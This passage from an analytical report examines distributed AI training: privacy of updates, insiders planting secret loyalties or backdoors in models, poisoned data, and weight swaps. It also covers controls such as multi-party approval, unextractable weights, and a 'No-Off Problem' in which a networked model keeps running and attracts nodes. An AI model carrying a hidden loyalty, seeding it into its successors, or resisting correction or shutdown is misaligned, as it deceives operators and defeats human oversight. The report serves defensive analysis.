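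The regulators warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. Organisations have to assess both case by case, and should consider the risk from updates when they first design the system. A local model can reveal more than the merged one because it has just been trained on one organisation's data. Federated learning also makes data quality harder to check, since nobody can compare records from different sources or examine the whole dataset.

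The briefing says that reconstructing data from updates is complicated, probably impossible in most cases and limited to a fraction of the data. The 2026 results on photographs and text now make that look too reassuring for some systems, though those attacks work only under certain conditions. The regulators suggest protecting privacy with encryption, secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy, and add that no single technique is enough. They also suggest checking individual updates for anomalies to stop poisoning, but do not explain how a server could do this when secure aggregation hides those updates.

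An assessment made at the design stage can also become outdated, because a server that has kept the hospitals' old updates can try each new attack on them.

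## Who controls the code, the weights and the off-switch

Robust averaging, checks on work and encrypted updates all rely on the training program being trustworthy. Someone who writes that program, chooses the data or releases the finished model doesn't need to outvote the honest nodes to capture the model, because honest nodes run the program they are given.

### Models that secretly serve one party

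The most worrying use of such control is to give a model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that someone has deliberately trained to advance a particular party's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. That party, the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. The term excludes models that openly favour their maker, for example because of their published instructions.

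A secret loyalty can be as simple as a backdoor, such as a password that makes the model insert a particular flaw into a program. In the most ambitious version, the model needs no password. It looks for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation and decides for itself how best to do so.

Forethought expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors so that every later model from the same company shared its loyalty. An insider could also spread a password by putting it in the company's code or the model's standing instructions, and copies of the model that saw it would pass it on to other copies. Forethought also describes a password that only removes the model's safety limits. This is less dangerous in itself but may be much harder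 to prevent, and an insider could use the unrestricted model to plant a loyalty in the next one.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might soon be able to. Narrower loyalties are already possible. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones at realistic levels of access. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

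The summary also mentions Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended. If so, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, though a deliberate secret loyalty could look much the same.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and company insiders are moderately likely ones. They are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers are also a risk because they work directly with the training code and data.

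### Why adding nodes does not help

| What the captor controls | Possible attack | What honest nodes do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Plant the loyalty before the run | Train from the weights they receive |
| Training code | Add a hidden step that alters the data or weights | Run the code |
| List of training data | Include poisoned documents | Train on them correctly |
| Final fine-tuning | Add the loyalty after the run | Nothing, because their work is over |
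| Release | Publish or deploy different weights | Nothing, unless they can compare the weights with their own |

Suppose 1,000 honest nodes spend a month training a model, and the organiser then spends an afternoon fine-tuning it on one machine. The number of nodes and their aggregation rule would not stop the organiser from using that fine-tuning to make the model loyal to a particular person or group.

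The end of training is also the best time to plant a secret loyalty in a model because, as Banerjee points out in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), later training can erode it. A loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long run has to survive three more months of training, so the attacker may also have to train the model to resist correction. The network's safeguards did not cover the final fine-tuning of Covenant-72B, though nothing suggests that the organisers misused that stage.

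Forethought thinks that if a company doesn't guard against it, swapping the model's weights is probably the easiest way to put a secretly loyal model into wide use, because the replacement never has to go through an audit.

Distributed training can offer some protection if node operators can read the code and the data list and refuse to take part. But refusing works only if the organiser needs those particular operators, and in an open run the organiser may be able to replace them.

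### Dividing authority inside one company

A company can keep its training in one place and still make it hard for any one employee to change a model unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend controls at several points:

- Several people must approve every change to the training data or the data filters, and every release.
- Logs record these changes and approvals on storage that nobody can edit later.
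- The company cryptographically signs each saved version of the weights, with a record of the data and settings that produced it.
- An independent check confirms that the released weights match the approved version, and the company repeats the comparison while the model is in use.

If a release needs three approvals and each approver independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in 8,000. But if all three work for an executive who can dismiss them, their approvals may give little protection against that executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore seems right to recommend that strict limits on access to the training system apply to executives too.

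The summary also advises governments to get their testing tools from someone other than the developer, because an attacker can compromise the tools too. It cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to screen for harmful content.

Outside auditors' one advantage is that there are few plausible principals, so auditors could test how a model behaves towards each of them. Banerjee estimates there are about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes all the technical insiders at leading companies.

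A finished model is easier to control than a training run. Finished weights can be checked against a known hash, but weights in training change at every step, so there is nothing to compare them with. Keeping every version would take too much storage. A model with 1 trillion weights at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes per copy, or 200 petabytes for 100,000 steps. An auditor could instead repeat parts of the run, but this requires reproducible arithmetic, which Arun and colleagues have achieved only with one GPU per node.

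Approving the data is also difficult. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model that trains on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. To get enough past the filter for the 250-document attack, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.0003 per cent of the training data.

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that leading companies were auditing their finished models but were not reliably preventing swaps or keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these controls slow everyday work, which discourages companies from adopting them.

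### Dividing authority among independent parties

Internal controls protect best against a lone employee, and much less against the owner or a government that can give the owner orders. To guard against either of them, some approvals have to come from parties the owner can't dismiss.

Suppose five universities train a model together, and at least four must sign the code, the data list, the final fine-tuning and the release. One corrupt university could not then change the model alone. The universities could even train the model in a single rented data centre to avoid the inefficiency of distributed training, although the data centre's owner could then interfere with the run. If one organiser controls all four steps, that organiser can change the model alone, even when the run is spread over five continents.

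Sharing authority among the five universities slows urgent corrections and lets any two of them block a release. If they also divide the computation and let strangers join, they risk poisoned updates and fake identities.

Buyers can get some of the same protection by using models from several companies. Banerjee argues that if one company's model is secretly loyal to a certain person, the others probably aren't, so the models can check each other's work. This resembles voting among separately trained models, with one voter per company. The protection fails if one attacker gets into every company, or if one company's models become so much better that no other model can check them. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will get that far ahead. Poisoned web data used by several companies could also affect all their models at once.

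### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether authority is really divided. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a network that hosts many separate projects called subnets. Three people jointly manage the digital signatures that authorise upgrades to the network.

On 9 April 2026, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. He alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled the three-person group and made changes without consensus, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported that Steeves replied the next day to four more specific allegations.

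| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets | Steeves had no power to do this, but sold some tokens in the subnets because they were not running, which affected payments as any sale does |
| Steeves took away Covenant's ability to moderate its own channels | Steeves temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability |
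| Steeves unilaterally deprecated Covenant's subnet infrastructure | Steeves was not sure what this meant |
| Steeves applied pressure through large, visible token sales | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not answer the claim about control over upgrades. These public statements don't prove either account. Some users criticised Covenant for not warning its community before it left.

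Even on Steeves's account, an investor can reduce payments to a project by selling its tokens. He described this as every holder's right, but a large holder can presumably have a much larger effect. Requiring several signatures for upgrades adds no protection if the same person directs all the signers. Bittensor's main token fell 15 per cent within two hours of Dare's announcement, which reduced the value of payments across the network, including those to people who had no part in the dispute.

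### Weights that no participant can collect

A participant with a complete copy of the weights can fine-tune or sell the model without anyone's approval. Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages so that no node holds a complete copy, but an attacker can keep leaving and rejoining under new names until it has copied every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the weights regularly so that the model's answers stay the same but stages copied at different times no longer fit together.

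The researchers work at Pluralis, and their aim is partly commercial. If participants could copy the finished model, they could offer it outside the network, and the people who paid for the training might never recover their costs.

The method uses matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its result by a matrix V, and the next stage begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. At regular intervals, the nodes do the following:

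1. The first node picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, which undoes its effect. It sends both to the second node.
2. The first node replaces V with VT.
3. The second node replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both nodes delete T and T⁻¹.

The two changes cancel out, because

VT × T⁻¹U = VU

For example, let V have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let U be the column (3, 1), and let T have the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If the input is (1, 1), the first node sends (1, 3) and the second computes 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. After the change, V has the rows (−2, 1) and (−1, 0), and U becomes the column (−1, 3). The first node now sends (−3, 1), and the second computes (−3) × (−1) + 1 × 3, which is still 6. But an attacker who combines the old V with the new U gets 1 × (−1) + 3 × 3 = 8 instead of 6.

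The overheads are small. When the nodes changed the weights every 30 seconds, a model with 1 billion weights took 3 per cent longer to answer and needed 0.1 per cent more bandwidth and 10 per cent more GPU memory. Changing the weights every 100 steps during training lengthened it by 1.6 per cent. With 32-bit numbers, 10,000 changes hardly affected the model's perplexity. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors eventually made the model unusable unless the system kept a more precise copy of the weights on disk.

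### How hard the model is to steal

Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, that the attacker controls a small share of the nodes, and that the network assigns nodes to stages at random. A node sees the transforms made while it holds a stage, so it can convert its copy forward or back by one change. For ordinary language models, the attacker must therefore copy every stage within three consecutive changes.

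If p is the attacker's share of the nodes, R is the number of copies of each stage, S is the number of stages and T is now the number of changes, the chance of success is roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

as long as 3pR is small. Suppose a model has 16 stages with ten copies each, and the nodes change the weights a million times, which takes about a year at 30-second intervals. By the full version of the formula, an attacker with 1 per cent of the nodes has about a 0.04 per cent chance of collecting a matching set. With 2 per cent of the nodes, the chance is about 96 per cent. It is also about 96 per cent if the attacker has 1 per cent but each stage has 20 copies, so the spare copies that keep a run going also make the model easier to steal.

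These figures are pessimistic because the formula assumes that the network reassigns nodes after every change. Long and colleagues recommend that nodes keep the same stage and that newcomers wait for two changes before starting.

An attacker could also collect stages that don't match and repair the model with further training. Long and colleagues tested this on a model with 1 billion weights. The combined model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Reducing that to 20 took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to reach the same level from scratch. That would stop a small group of thieves, but a rival company or a government that could afford the whole run would save up to 40 per cent of the tokens.

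An attack that takes less compute is possible if the same text passes through the model before and after a series of changes. With enough matching activations, an attacker could calculate the combined transform and realign the stages. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent. Their tests ran on single machines, so they don't show how well the method works over real networks. The method also doesn't work directly with Adam, a very common training algorithm, because Adam keeps squares of past gradients, which lose the signs that the transform needs.

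Hiding the weights protects against theft but makes other kinds of capture harder to detect. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect or disable the weights, which rules out some safety tests and could help people who want to run harmful services. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results. But that means testing from outside, which Banerjee and Aarne think is unlikely to find backdoors or sophisticated secret loyalties.

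The transforms would also interfere with SENTINEL, because each one changes what normal activations look like. SENTINEL's trusted verifiers would presumably need to know every transform to adjust their running averages, and anyone who broke into the verifiers could use that information to realign stolen stages.

### The case for public recipes and shared ownership

In the 2024 essay that introduced this approach, Long argues that a model trained and owned by a network would be safer than one owned by a company. The network would publish its training recipe and data mix, so users could look for hidden behaviour instead of trusting the developer. Participants would own shares in proportion to the computing power they contributed, so smaller countries and organisations could have a say in a model that none could afford alone. Developers would also have less reason to race each other if cooperation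 produced the strongest models.

Long also compares the network with open release, where anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards by fine-tuning it. If the weights never leave the network, many participants would have to agree to such a change.

These are advantages over a company that trains in secret, but Long overstates them in claiming that public recipes remove the entire risk of poisoned models. People may not find 250 poisoned documents among trillions of published tokens. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Ownership in proportion to computing power also favours whoever has the most of it. Long notes that large data centres could join such a network, so a rich enough company could presumably buy a controlling share.

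Long expects payment to attract far more hardware than volunteers would provide. Bitcoin pays its miners, and mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. That is roughly 70 times what 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would use, the number Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But mining machines can't train models, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs.

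### The No-Off Problem

Long concedes that shared control creates a serious new danger, the "No-Off Problem". A company can cut the power to its servers, but a model distributed across a network keeps running as long as the remaining nodes hold all its layers between them. To stop a dangerous model, enough participants would have to withdraw at about the same time.

The redundancy that protects a training run from accidents and sabotage also makes it harder to stop when there is good reason to. If a model has 16 stages with 50 copies each, and 90 per cent of the 800 nodes shut down at random, the chance that at least one copy of every stage survives is still about 92 per cent.

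Participants may not want to leave either, because a powerful model would earn them money. Long warns that the model could also attract new nodes, or influence people to provide them. Outsiders could try to derail further training with bad gradients, but this would fail if the network became very good at checking work. They might then have to disrupt the communication networks it runs on.

Long nevertheless concludes that this approach would reduce risk overall. The argument is stronger for the risk of a few companies having too much power than for the risk of a model that has to be stopped within hours. So far the problem is mostly hypothetical, because current runs still have central parts, such as Pluralis's authorisation server and the storage service behind Covenant-72B. If organisers remove these single points of failure, they will also remove the places where someone could stop the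 run.

### Governments and the central switch

Regulators would have the same difficulty. They can send an order to a company, but an anonymous network with nodes in many countries may have nobody who can carry it out. A developer could also hide a run by spreading it over small sites, though training would then be less efficient, by the amount Rahman estimated. For now, regulators could usually send their orders to the run's organiser.

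The US government showed how quickly a central switch can work when it restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports, citing news agencies, that on 12 June the government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The Miami Herald reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

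The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Anthropic had no way to apply the order by nationality, so it cut off both models for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available, and the company said it was working to restore access to the two it had disabled.

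If the models had posed an urgent danger, such speed could have been very valuable. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), officials said that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. But the switch was also crude, cutting off American customers whom the order did not cover. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Long had warned in 2024 that developers' home countries would set the rules for users elsewhere who never chose those governments. A network with no centre would have been much harder to suspend, whether or not the order was wise.

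A network could be built to stop unless its members agree to continue. Suppose seven organisations run a model together, and the software shuts down unless at least five of them sign a renewal every day. Any three could then stop the model by refusing to sign, but no single organisation could stop it or keep it running. A government could still pressure three of them to shut down a harmless model. The off-switch would also fail if nodes that together held all the model's layers replaced the software with a version that did not check for signatures.
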